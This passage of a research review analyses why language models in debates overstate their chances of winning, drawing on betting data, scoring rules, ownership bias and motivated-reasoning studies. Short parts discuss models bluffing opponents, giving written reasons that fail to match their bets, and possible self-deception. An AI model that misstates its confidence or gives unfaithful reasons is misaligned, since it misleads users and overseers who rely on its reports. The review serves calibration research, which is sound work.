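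The averages that Prasad and Nguyen report for each model show how much the two measures can differ. If we fit the same line to the ten models' average bets, the slope from opening to closing is about −0.1 in debates between different models. It is about −0.7 in self-debates where the prompt gave the chance of winning as exactly 50 percent, mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max opened lowest and rose most. By this measure the models look the opposite of entrenched, even though their average confidence rose in both conditions. Ten averages give a crude estimate, and random variation in the opening bets also lowers the slope, because an unusually low opening bet leaves more room to rise.

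He et al. also overstate Molavi's result when they cite him for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. Molavi shows that the property requires the agent to have correct expectations about the evidence.

#### What the scores showed

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from three areas: forecasts of real events, opinions posted on the internet forum r/ChangeMyView to invite counterarguments, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. The researchers gave the models no special instructions, told them to think critically, or told them to argue only for their existing belief. In some runs a model reasoned alone step by step (chain of thought), and in others two copies of a model argued opposing positions.

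With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. The average per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for the forum posts. All three negative scores came from conference papers, under the instructions to argue only for the existing belief. This is odd because those instructions should have made entrenchment worse.

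The scores were also somewhat related to accuracy. Among the chain-of-thought runs on forecasts, those that scored near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent to yes-or-no questions. Those that scored about 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25.

In debates on forecasting questions, by contrast, none of the 18 scores was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.09 to 0.06 and averaged about −0.01. The debate scores appear to be less precise than the chain-of-thought scores, since a debate score of −0.09 was not significant while a chain-of-thought score of 0.01 was. The lack of significant results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

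Debate did not remove entrenchment on the other subjects either. Scores were positive in 35 of the 36 combinations for forum posts and conference papers, 15 of them significantly. A regression across all the subjects led He and colleagues to conclude that debate reduces entrenchment compared with chain of thought, but most of the support seems to come from the forecasts.

#### Whose beliefs the study measured

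In He and colleagues' forecasting study, a separate model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the text and supplied a probability after each step. The debaters did not report their own confidence, so the result does not clearly contradict Prasad and Nguyen's finding that arguing against a copy fails to keep a model's confidence in check.

He and colleagues describe these numbers as the beliefs that the reasoning expresses, but they asked GPT-4o for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". Other models and two human readers gave similar numbers, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. This is good evidence that different readers react to the text in similar ways, but the writer may have been more or less confident than any of them.

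Debaters can be much more confident than someone reading the debate. Two copies of a model might write equally strong speeches and each bet 85 on winning, while a reader stays at 50 percent because the arguments balance. The reader is also estimating whether an event will happen, while each debater is estimating whether it will win the debate. The debaters' confidence could therefore have escalated strongly even though the scores in the forecasting debates were near zero.

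## Do the numbers say what the models expect?

A bet of 80 may be a debater's estimate that it has an 80 percent chance of winning. It may also be a stake of 80 points, placed to try for a large payout, or a number that matches the confident speech the debater has just written. We can call a high bet overconfident only if it is a forecast.

### The payment rule

According to the appendix of Prasad and Nguyen's paper, the winner of a debate receives its own bet and the opponent's, and the loser forfeits its bet. The wording allows two interpretations, and neither rewards a debater for betting its true chance of winning.

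Let *p* be the debater's chance of winning, *b* its bet and *c* the opponent's bet. When the bets are private, *b* can't affect *c*, and it can't affect *p* because the judges never see it. If everything the winner receives is profit, the debater gains *b* + *c* when it wins and loses *b* when it doesn't:

Expected gain = *p*(*b* + *c*) − (1 − *p*)*b* = *pc* + (2*p* − 1)*b*

When *p* is above 50 percent, the expected gain grows with the bet, so the debater should bet 100 whether *p* is 51 percent or 99 percent. Below 50 percent it should bet zero, and at exactly 50 percent all bets are equally good.

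The rule might instead describe a pot into which both debaters put their stakes. The winner then gets its own stake back, so its profit is only *c*:

Expected gain = *pc* − (1 − *p*)*b*

Now a debater that bets more loses more if it is defeated and gains nothing extra if it wins, so its best bet is zero unless it is certain it will win.

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected result. The quadratic rule is a common example. Suppose a debater starts with 100 points and loses 100 times the squared gap between its report *r*, written as a fraction, and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss):

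Expected loss = 100 × [*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = 100 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²]

The debater controls only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*.

The three payment schemes give very different incentives to a debater with a 60 percent chance of winning whose opponent has bet 70:

| Bet | Expected points, all profit | Expected points, own stake returned | Expected points, quadratic rule |
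|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| 60 | 54 | 18 | 76 |
| 80 | 58 | 10 | 72 |
| 100 | 62 | 2 | 60 |

Even the quadratic rule is lenient toward moderate exaggeration. Saying 80 instead of 60 costs only four points out of 100.

These calculations assume that the debater cares only about its average number of points. A cautious bettor might stake something between zero and 100, but the amount still wouldn't normally equal its percentage chance of winning. For instance, under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, a bettor with a chance *p* of winning an even-money bet stakes 2*p* − 1 of its money. Someone with 100 points and a 75 percent chance of winning would stake 50.

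### Did the models play for points?

The payment rule could have influenced only debaters that knew about it, and Prasad and Nguyen's code should show whether the prompts included it. Whether or not the models knew the rule, their bets suggest that most of them weren't maximizing their points. In the debates between different models, every closing bet was above 50, which makes no sense if the best bet is zero. The average was 83, which is too low if the best bet for a favorite is 100.

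In some self-debates, the prompt gave the chance of winning as exactly 50 percent. At those odds, a debater playing for points should either bet zero or have no reason to prefer one bet over another. The steady bets of about 50 from o3-mini and QwQ-32B look more like stated probabilities than attempts to win points, unless the models copied the number from the prompt.

At least one debater did consider the payout. In a sample of private reasoning that Prasad and Nguyen print, the model bets the maximum for "the max dividend". If all the winnings are profit, the maximum is the right bet whenever the chance of winning is above 50 percent, so the bet shows that the model thought it was more likely to win than lose, but not how confident it was.

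If all the debaters had reasoned like this, a debate in which both bet 100 would still show mutual overestimation, because both would have to think they were more likely to win than lose. But we couldn't infer anything from the size of an increase in a bet, because a model whose estimate rose from 49 to 51 percent would raise its bet from zero to 100.

Even when a model's stated confidence is meant as a probability, the model may use the scale unevenly. In *CRAwDAD*, neither model reported less than 60 percent confidence in an answer, and both seldom chose a number between 65 and 80. Avoiding low numbers is reasonable on a yes-or-no question, because a model with less than 50 percent confidence in one answer should give the other. A debater can't change sides, so it needs the numbers below 50. Models that usually rate answers they chose themselves might keep avoiding those numbers in debates,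 which would push their bets above 50. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening bets averaged below 50 in the ordinary self-debates.

### Do the reasons match the bets?

Prasad and Nguyen also had another model judge whether each bet matched the private reasons that the betting model gave for it. The bets matched in 83 to 94 percent of cases. When they didn't, overbetting (a bet higher than the reasons supported) was more common than underbetting in all three self-debate conditions.

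The mismatches make Prasad and Nguyen worry that the models' written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. This is a lot to conclude from a mismatch in 6 to 17 percent of cases. The evaluator had to turn prose into a number, and it's unclear whether "a slight edge" means 55 or 65 percent. With a single evaluator, we can't tell how many of the mismatches are the evaluator's mistakes. A second evaluator, or a person checking a sample, would help.

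A real mismatch may also have an innocent explanation. For example, a debater may call the debate close but say it is betting 100 for the payout.

The mismatches are too rare to account for the high bets. In the ordinary self-debates, the closing bets were on average 25 points too high. Even if 17 percent of the bets didn't match their reasons and all of these were overbets, they would have to exceed the reasons by almost 150 points each to raise the average by 25 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the excess therefore comes from bets that fit the reasons, so the reasons were overconfident too.

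But this agreement doesn't prove that the models were sincere. They gave the bet and the reasons under the same instructions, right after the same speech, so a model that bet in character presumably explained its bet in character too.

Models' confidence can also be consistent without indicating whether their answers are right. In the multi-agent debates of *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the models' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether their answers were correct. Answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent or more were right about 58 percent of the time, slightly less often than answers with a confidence between 60 and 70 percent, which were right 62.9 percent of the time. Debate made confidence a little more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at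 random, the right answer had the higher confidence about 54 percent of the time in the first round and 61 percent in the second, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### How much does the timing explain?

Each debater bet before reading the opponent's latest speech, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side than from the other. It had seen one speech of its own and none of the opponent's after the openings, two and one after the rebuttals, and three and two after the closings.

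This probably raised the bets, because the debater had just made several points that nobody had answered yet. A careful forecaster would allow for the opponent's unseen speech being equally good. A model that judges only the text it has seen would make too high an opening bet, even if it assessed that text fairly.

The increase from round to round is harder to explain this way. Suppose a debater starts at 50, gains ten points of confidence whenever it writes a speech, and loses ten whenever it reads one from its opponent. If it always bets right after writing, its three bets are all 60, which is too high but doesn't rise. For the bets to be 60, 65 and 70, it must lose only five points from each of the opponent's speeches. Confidence therefore escalates only if the debater gains more from writing its next speech than it loses from reading the opponent's last one.

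The timing could contribute to this if later speeches raise confidence more than earlier ones. When a debater bets after its opening, it has had nothing to respond to. After its rebuttal, it has a reply to everything it has read, which might explain some of the first increase of about five points. Its position is much the same after its closing, so something else must explain the second, slightly larger increase. The instructions for the closing speech may have contributed, since they included explaining why the points the debater had lost didn't matter.

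The timing of the bets doesn't make an increase inevitable, either. Gemini 2.0 Flash bet at the same points as the other models, but its average bet fell slightly when its opponent was a different model.

Experimenters could measure the effect by asking for more estimates: before each speech, after it, and after the debater has read the opponent's speech. The fairest test of escalation would compare estimates made after reading both openings with those made after reading both closings. At each of those points, both debaters have read the same text, with an equal number of speeches from each side. Prasad and Nguyen did not collect bets after the debaters had read both closings.

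### Forecast, performance or wager?

The high bets have three main interpretations. The models may sincerely overestimate their chances, they may be performing the role of an advocate, or they may be betting strategically.

#### Sincere miscalibration

On this interpretation, a bet is the model's best estimate of its chance of winning, and the estimate is too high. Language models do overrate themselves even when they have no opponent, role or payout. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess people's age at death, the models were about as overconfident as the debaters in their opening bets against different models.

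In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people who did worse than they had predicted became less overconfident afterward, though they remained somewhat so, while the chatbots "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident", according to Cash, the study's lead author. The researchers collected data over two years and found overconfidence in successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Those chatbots had no side to defend, so models can become more confident when they should become less so even without playing an advocate.

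The debaters also opened with lower bets on average when the prompt described the opponent as an equally capable copy. We'd expect this if the bets were forecasts, but a model playing a role might also act less confident against a strong opponent.

#### Performing a role

A debater that has just argued that it should win may bet high because a low bet, such as 40, would be out of character for an advocate. Language models learn to produce text that fits what came before, so they could bet high without estimating how the judge will decide.

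Models can argue for things they wouldn't otherwise say, as Carro and colleagues saw when models took the side that would please the judge. But the debater's role doesn't force every model to bet high. In the self-debates where the prompt gave the odds, o3-mini and QwQ-32B had to write the same kind of combative speeches, and both bet about 50. If they were performing in the other debates, the one sentence giving the odds was enough to stop them.

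#### Strategic betting

A model bets strategically when it chooses a number for its effects, such as a larger payout or a discouraged opponent. The amounts suggest that few models were trying to maximize the payout. Bluffing to discourage the opponent explains little of the inflation, because in most of the debates the opponent couldn't see the bets, and when it could, the bets were much the same. Bluffing might seem worthwhile when the opponent can see the bets, since the models in *CRAwDAD* tended to find more confident arguments more persuasive, although the confidence score itself may not have been the reason.

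That leaves sincere miscalibration and performance, which can't be distinguished with the existing data. The answer may differ between models, and it may not always be clear-cut, because a language model might not have a single expectation about the verdict. A person who plays an advocate usually has an opinion about the case that doesn't depend on the role, but a model could output 80 when prompted as an advocate and 50 when prompted as a reader, without either number being its "real" expectation. It would then be more useful to ask which prompt produces the numbers that best predict the verdict.

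### Is it self-deception?

A self-deceived person holds a more accurate estimate than the one they state, yet believes the stated one enough to act on it. An inflated estimate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has deceived itself about its chances of winning.

A sincerely miscalibrated model isn't deceiving itself, because it has only one estimate, which is wrong. A model that is performing or bluffing may have a more accurate estimate than the number it gives, but it doesn't have to believe that number, so it isn't necessarily deceiving itself either.

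Evidence of self-deception would have to show that the model holds both the high estimate and the lower one. Suppose a debater puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, and we offer it 60 percent of the prize to stop the debate. If it maximizes its average winnings, it should refuse if it expects to win 80 percent of the time and accept if it privately expects even odds. Now suppose it refuses, but the same model puts the debater's chance at 50 percent when we ask the same question without assigning a role. That would be some evidence of self-deception, although the two prompts may simply produce two different estimates.

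The private reasons don't provide evidence of self-deception. When a model gave reasons that implied a lower chance of winning than its bet did, it had written the two side by side, which looks more like inconsistency than like hiding a belief from itself. For now, calling the inflated bets "self-deception" is a metaphor.

### How to tell the explanations apart

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test that separates these explanations for win estimates in debates with assigned sides. Several tests are possible, and research in other settings shows some of the difficulties.

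The simplest test is to ask the model outside its role. After a speech, the experimenter could tell the model that it no longer represents either side and ask which side the judge will choose. If its confidence dropped toward 50, that would suggest the model had been overstating it to suit the role. If its confidence stayed high, the model would probably be sincere, but it might still favor the speeches because they appear in the conversation as its own (ownership bias).

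To remove both the role and the authorship, the experimenter can give the speeches, with neutral labels, to a new copy of the model and ask for each side's chance of winning. For a fair comparison, this copy should read only what the debater had read when it bet, which includes one extra speech from the debater's side. A second copy reads what the opponent had read. If the first copy's estimate for the debater's side and the second copy's estimate for the opponent's side add up to about 150, as the original opening bets did, the extra speech is enough to explain the inflation. If they add up to 100, the role or the authorship must be responsible.

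The outside readers in the study by He and colleagues came fairly close to this test, but they estimated whether events would happen, not who would win. A fresh context can also affect accuracy if it leaves out earlier rounds. In one comparison in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, models were right 83.6 percent of the time when they could see the full history of earlier rounds and 78.8 percent when it was hidden. An experimenter who wants to remove only the role should therefore keep all the speeches in the context.

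To test whether the models had been treating the question as a wager, the prompt could explain a proper scoring rule (the quadratic rule) and ask for a probability. But the model receives nothing, so the rule works only if the model responds as if the reward were real. Even for people, imaginary money can be a poor substitute for real money. Econlib, an economics website, recounts an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people chose whether to bet on their own performance in a test. When the test was hard, 56 percent bet on themselves with no money at stake, but only 39 percent did so for a real $10 reward. When it was easy, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. The researchers described the choices made for real money on the hard test as underconfident, so paying people didn't simply make them accurate.

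An experimenter can also offer the debater a choice between a prize for winning the debate and a stated random chance of the same prize, then vary that chance until the debater switches. If the debater prefers the debate to a 60 percent lottery but not to a 70 percent one, it estimates its chance of winning at between 60 and 70 percent. This method works whether the debater is cautious or reckless, because both options offer the same prize. But the model still has to care about an imaginary prize.

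Researchers with access to the model's token probabilities could ask it to name the winner and look up the probability of each side's name. This avoids any tendency to choose particular numbers. But the model is still answering as an advocate, and if it would give its side an 80 percent chance of winning, it may just as readily name that side as the winner. Token probabilities would therefore be most useful combined with a question asked outside the role.

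Researchers could also look for a hidden estimate in the model's internal activity. They can often find a direction there that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and might use something similar to read off which side it expects to win. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The study ran a version of Google's Gemma on replayed conversations that involved role-play or attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and tracked how it represented the truth of various statements. Its representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but those of statements related to the conversation could change dramatically. The changes appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers and persisted in the later ones.

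If a debater's internal activity indicated a strong expectation of winning, that might therefore be another effect of the assigned role. A reliable internal sign of even odds in a model that was betting 80 would be more informative, because it would be evidence that the model held a more accurate estimate than the one it gave.

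## What drives the inflation, and what lowers it?

If the bets are at least partly sincere, five things might raise them. The debater has a side to defend, and it wrote some of the speeches it is assessing. Training may have made it tend to state high confidence. It may rate itself the better debater. And its own arguments accumulate in the text it reads before each bet. Several of these causes could act at once, but they would produce different patterns.

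| Possible cause | First bet | Later bets |
|---|---|---|
| Having a side to defend | High, even before the debater writes anything | Rise if the debater reads each new speech in its side's favor |
| Having written the speeches | High once the debater has written one | Rise if each new speech of its own adds confidence |
| Habit of stating high confidence | High against any opponent | Stay level |
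| Belief in being the better debater | Lower against an equal or stronger opponent | Stay level, or fall if the opponent turns out to be good |
| Accumulating arguments of its own | Only slightly above 50 | Rise every round |

The debates test only some of these predictions. Every debater had been assigned a side, had just written a speech and had been trained as an assistant, so the data can't show what happens to confidence when any one of these is absent.

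### Does each model think it is the better debater?

The models' opening bets averaged about nine points lower against an equally competent copy than against a different model. The models may have assumed they were better than their opponents, since learning that the opponent was an equal should remove that part of their confidence. But the bets against different models were 23 points too high, so the other 14 points need a different explanation. The escalation does too, because it was about as large against a copy.

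Even the nine points may not reflect a comparison of skill. Prasad and Nguyen ran another set of self-debates in which they told each model that it faced a highly skilled debater. Opening bets averaged 63.9, almost the same as when they told each model that it faced an equally skilled copy of itself. A model that thought itself an average debater should have bet below 50 against a highly skilled one. Perhaps the models considered themselves highly skilled too, or perhaps any mention of a capable opponent makes them somewhat more cautious. Individual models also reacted differently, despite the similar averages. Gemma 3 27B opened at 54.6 against the "highly skilled" opponent and 68.8 against the copy, while DeepSeek Chat bet more against the "highly skilled" opponent (62.5) than against the copy (54.6).

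Independent evidence suggests that models favor whichever model they identify as themselves. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two model names after each word. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude matched their own names with the positive words and their rivals' names with the negative ones in 87 to 98 percent of cases. The preference vanished when GPT-4o ran through the developer programming interface, where it did not reliably identify which model it was. The preference returned when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and switched to Gemini when they told it that it was Gemini. Telling Gemini to be neutral and unbiased did not change its preference.

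However, associating positive words with a name is very different from predicting a verdict. Self-preference of this kind could make a debater overrate its own side, but it gives no reason to expect the rating to rise during the debate.

### Why repeating "50 percent" is not better judgment

Prasad and Nguyen lowered the bets most by adding a sentence that gave the odds as exactly 50 percent. But a model can repeat that number without assessing the debate. o3-mini bet exactly 50 in all 12 of its openings and all 12 of its closings. Those bets are perfectly calibrated on average but don't distinguish winning debates from losing ones.

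A good forecaster would have started from the 50 percent and moved up or down. If the Opposition had the easier side, as the AI jury's verdicts suggest it might have, a forecaster defending the motion should have ended below 50 more than half the time. The forecaster should also have bet less after a weak rebuttal than after a strong one.

An experiment could test how much of the effect comes from copying the number in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model that its opponent is an identical copy but give a false chance of winning, such as 30 or 70 percent. A model that reasons from the equality of the two debaters should reject the false number and bet near 50, while one that copies would bet 30 or 70. In practice, nobody knows the right number to put in the prompt outside self-debates.

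### A habit of stating high confidence

Post-training, in which developers teach a raw language model (the base model) to follow instructions and hold conversations, tends to harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the four answers. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 19 for the post-trained ones. Formatting the question as a chat widened it to 22.

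One proposed cause is that developers often train models using a second model that scores their answers, and such scoring models tend to give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. Prasad and Nguyen also suggest that training texts contain more successes than failures, so they include few examples of someone realizing that they are losing.

Post-training is probably not the only source of the inflation. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a stated percentage, the format the debaters used, the base models were off by about 39 points on average, compared with 61 for the post-trained versions in chat format.

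A habit would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku opened with about the same bet whatever it knew of its opponent, but not why DeepSeek Chat bet so much less against a copy of itself. Prasad and Nguyen also suggest that models gravitate toward roughly 70 percent because people use words like "probably" for about that level of certainty, but this wouldn't explain why average bets ranged from 50 to 83 depending on the condition and the round. A habit may well account for part of the starting level, but a constant tendency can't make bets rise during a debate.

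### Does writing the speeches raise confidence?

The same paper contains the best evidence on whether authorship affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own reply, and in the other it was part of the user's message. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the word "true", by a stated percentage, and by a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

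Models were more confident in their "own" answers on all three measures, by an average of 16, 18 and 27 points. The researchers call this an ownership bias. Their headline figure of up to 26 percent is thus an average across models, and individual models varied far more. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the gap was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2, tested as a check on a commercial system, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

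This experiment is more relevant to debates than most research on quizzes, for two reasons. First, the researchers put each of the four answers in turn into the model's reply, including answers it would never have chosen, so the bias apparently doesn't depend on a free choice. A debater also speaks for a position it didn't pick. Second, they added up the model's confidence in the four answers. Only one answer could be right, so the total should have been 100 percent. It was between 198 and 315 percent, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135 and 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. Adding up two debaters' bets is the same kind of check, and that total is also too high.

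To reduce the inflation, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence. In the second pair of totals, this removes a good part of the inflation but not all of it. Some of the effect may come from a slight difference in wording, since one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

It is hard to guess how much this would help in a debate. For Gemma 3 27B, which also took part in the debates, the gap in stated percentages was 32 points on the main set of questions but less than 2 points on math problems. All the questions had correct answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to more subjective tasks.

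#### Sticking with an earlier choice

People tend to become more attached to an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call a choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested models for this bias by asking which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then offered advice from a second model with a stated accuracy, which they had made up so they could control the advice, and asked for a final answer. The researchers hid the model's first answer from it in some trials and left it visible in others.

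Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its mind in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. The lower rate of changing depended on the answer being attributed to Gemma itself. When the answer was attributed to a different model, Gemma changed its mind in 33.2 percent of cases with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden.

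This fits the debaters' high bets, but Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models overreacted to disagreement. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, advice against that answer moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while advice supporting it had roughly the right effect. If debaters reacted to opposing speeches the same way, their bets should have fallen.

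The difference may arise because disagreement from an adviser is more informative than disagreement from a debate opponent. If an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees with you, you have a reason to doubt your answer. A debate opponent would disagree whatever the truth was, so only the quality of its arguments is informative, and the debater is instructed to find fault with them. The two biases can also offset each other. When Gemma could see its own answer and received opposing advice, it was still overconfident by about 9 points on balance.

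### Does having a side to defend raise confidence?

A debater might overrate its chances because it is reasoning toward the conclusion it was assigned to defend. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning in people. The evidence on whether language models do it is mixed, and none of it comes from measuring win estimates.

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its own evaluation of him. Its evaluations shifted toward the position it had argued. The shift was much larger when the prompt nominally let the model choose which essay to write than when it ordered one, and differences in essay quality did not explain this. The debaters were also told which side to take, so we expect the weaker effect in them. The experiment also combines the two causes we want to separate, because GPT-4o both received a side and wrote the text.

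In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court as a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one of the parties, or without any role. Other models listed the facts in each decision, marked which ones helped the defense or the plaintiff, and checked which ones the summary included. They measured bias as the share of helpful facts included minus the share of harmful ones.

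The effects were small and uneven. In criminal cases, defense summaries favored the defendant by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model checked them. The prosecutor's summaries also favored the defendant, by 0.1 or 1.9 points. Summaries written without a role favored the defendant most, by nearly five points. In private-law cases, the two checking models disagreed about whether summaries for the plaintiff's attorney favored the plaintiff. The differences were somewhat larger for the court's legal reasoning, where defense summaries were about seven points more favorable to the defendant than the prosecutor's.

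Three people with Swiss legal training, who rated summaries of ten cases, saw a much stronger slant. They judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20 percent of its prosecution summaries. The tone and order of the arguments, which fact counts don't measure, may have influenced them. However, the defense attorney prompt instructed the model to present arguments supporting the client and to refute the other side. The study therefore shows that models write partisan text on request, which we knew from the debates, but not that they come to expect their client to win.

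When models have no assigned role, their motivated reasoning seems to be weak or at least unlike the human kind. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion on ten models, including three of the debaters (GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). In the original studies, some cues, such as a reminder of party loyalty, pushed people toward their party's position, while others encouraged them to be accurate. The researchers gave the models the same material but no party or personality, and compared how opinions varied across the conditions.

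No model followed the human pattern closely. GPT-4o mini came closest in one study, with a correlation of 0.53, but fell to −0.26 in another. Several models declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues had to exclude them from some comparisons. These results are weak evidence against motivated reasoning in debaters, because a reminder of party loyalty can't have much effect on a model that has no party. Debaters are assigned a side, and other studies did find that giving models a political affiliation or an occupation affected their answers.

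### Do its own arguments pile up?

A debater's conversation gets longer every round, and so does the amount of text in it arguing that the debater is right. This could explain why confidence rises, while most of the other causes need further assumptions to explain it. The debater's own share of the speeches falls, from all of them at the first bet to three fifths at the last. So if accumulation matters, the amount of favorable text must matter more than its share.

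Long conversations can change what models say they believe. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, then asked each model for its opinion again. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated belief in 54.7 percent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 percent. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its political opinions without an opponent, after reading long texts on political topics.

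These percentages count movement away from a model's first opinion, so they don't measure confidence in winning. If anything, they suggest that the other side's arguments persuade the model. Geng and colleagues also asked models to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points toward the opposite view. A model could move toward its opponent's opinion on the question and still expect the judge to prefer its own speeches. But the results don't support the idea that a longer debate by itself makes a model surer of its side.

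In related tests with one model persuading another, the models' stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds and then leveled off, while their choices of action kept changing for longer. The debaters' bets, by contrast, rose about as much in the second step as in the first.

Prasad and Nguyen's four-round debates also partly test whether confidence rises as a model's own text accumulates, because an extra round should then add to the rise. The five models in those debates gained 9 points, compared with about 8 over three rounds against different models and 10 against copies of themselves, so the extra speech made little difference. One of the five, QwQ-32B, fell to an average of 32 midway through the longer debates before ending at 58, although it had more of its own text in context midway than at the start. A steady gain with every speech looks unlikely, but with only 28 debates and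 an unexplained low starting point, these results don't rule out accumulation.

### Three prompts that lower the rise

Prasad and Nguyen tried three changes to the prompt in self-debates where they didn't tell the model the odds. In the first, they asked the model to think through why it would win, but also to explicitly consider why its opponent could win. In the second, they used a published technique called reasoning through perspective transition, which has the model look at the problem from different points of view. In the third, they told the model that its opponent was highly skilled.

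| Self-debate prompt | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Change of perspective | 71.0 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| Opponent "highly skilled" | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 6.7 |

All three interventions reduced the escalation, and Prasad and Nguyen rank them by how much. That ranking is misleading if the goal is an accurate estimate. The change of perspective roughly halved the rise, but only because the models started seven points higher, and they finished slightly more overconfident than with the ordinary prompt. DeepSeek Chat's final confidence was 81.7 with this prompt and 61.7 without it.

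Compared with the ordinary self-debates, considering why the opponent could win lowered the models' final bets by about five points, with seven of the ten models ending lower. Opening bets were three points higher, and more than half of that increase came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which opened at 60 instead of 43. The models still ended 20 points above the correct average.

The "highly skilled" prompt led to almost the same final average but a lower opening average, so it looks less effective when judged by the size of the rise. This result depends heavily on one model. Gemma 3 27B closed at 53, down from 86 in the ordinary self-debates, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.0 Flash) closed higher than they had in the ordinary self-debates.

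It makes sense that considering the opponent's case would affect the rise in bets more than the first bet. Before the first bet, the model has to predict the opposing arguments, and it may predict weak ones. Later it has real speeches to consider, and the instruction directs its attention to them. This suggests that part of the escalation comes from neglecting the opponent's arguments and that the starting level has some other source. The evidence is inconclusive, because an instruction to consider losing also hints that the bet should be lower. A fair test would check whether models cut their bets mainly in debates they go on to lose, since a prompt that lowers every bet by the same amount improves the average without improving judgment.

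### The missing control

None of these comparisons separates the effect of having a side from the effect of having written the speeches. A forecast from a neutral reader wouldn't either, because it would remove both at once. An experimenter could separate them by giving fresh copies of the model the same transcript and varying what they are told before they forecast the winner. A copy could be given no side, or be given a side and told that the speeches for it were its own or someone else's. In each condition, separate copies would estimate the two sides' chances of winning, which should add up to 100%.

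Every copy should read the same complete rounds, so that neither side has had an extra speech. If the total then fell to 100 even for copies with a side and speeches of "their own", the order in which the original debaters read and bet would be the main culprit. Otherwise the pattern of totals would point to a cause. Suppose the inflated total is 150 and a single cause produces all of it:

| What the copy is told | Habit | Side | Authorship |
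|---|---|---|---|
| No side, others wrote the speeches | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| A side, others wrote the speeches | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| No side, it wrote one side's speeches | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| A side, it wrote that side's speeches | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Intermediate totals would mean that several causes contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found totals well above 100 for answers attributed to the user, so even the neutral copies in the top row would probably show some inflation.

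The experimenter could also make assignment and authorship conflict by telling a copy that it represents the side in favor while showing it the speeches against as its own. If its estimate favors the side it represents, assignment matters more, and if it favors the side whose speeches it supposedly wrote, authorship does. An estimate near 50 would mean that the two effects cancel out or that neither is large. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with the sides swapped, because the copy may find one case better, and Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold.

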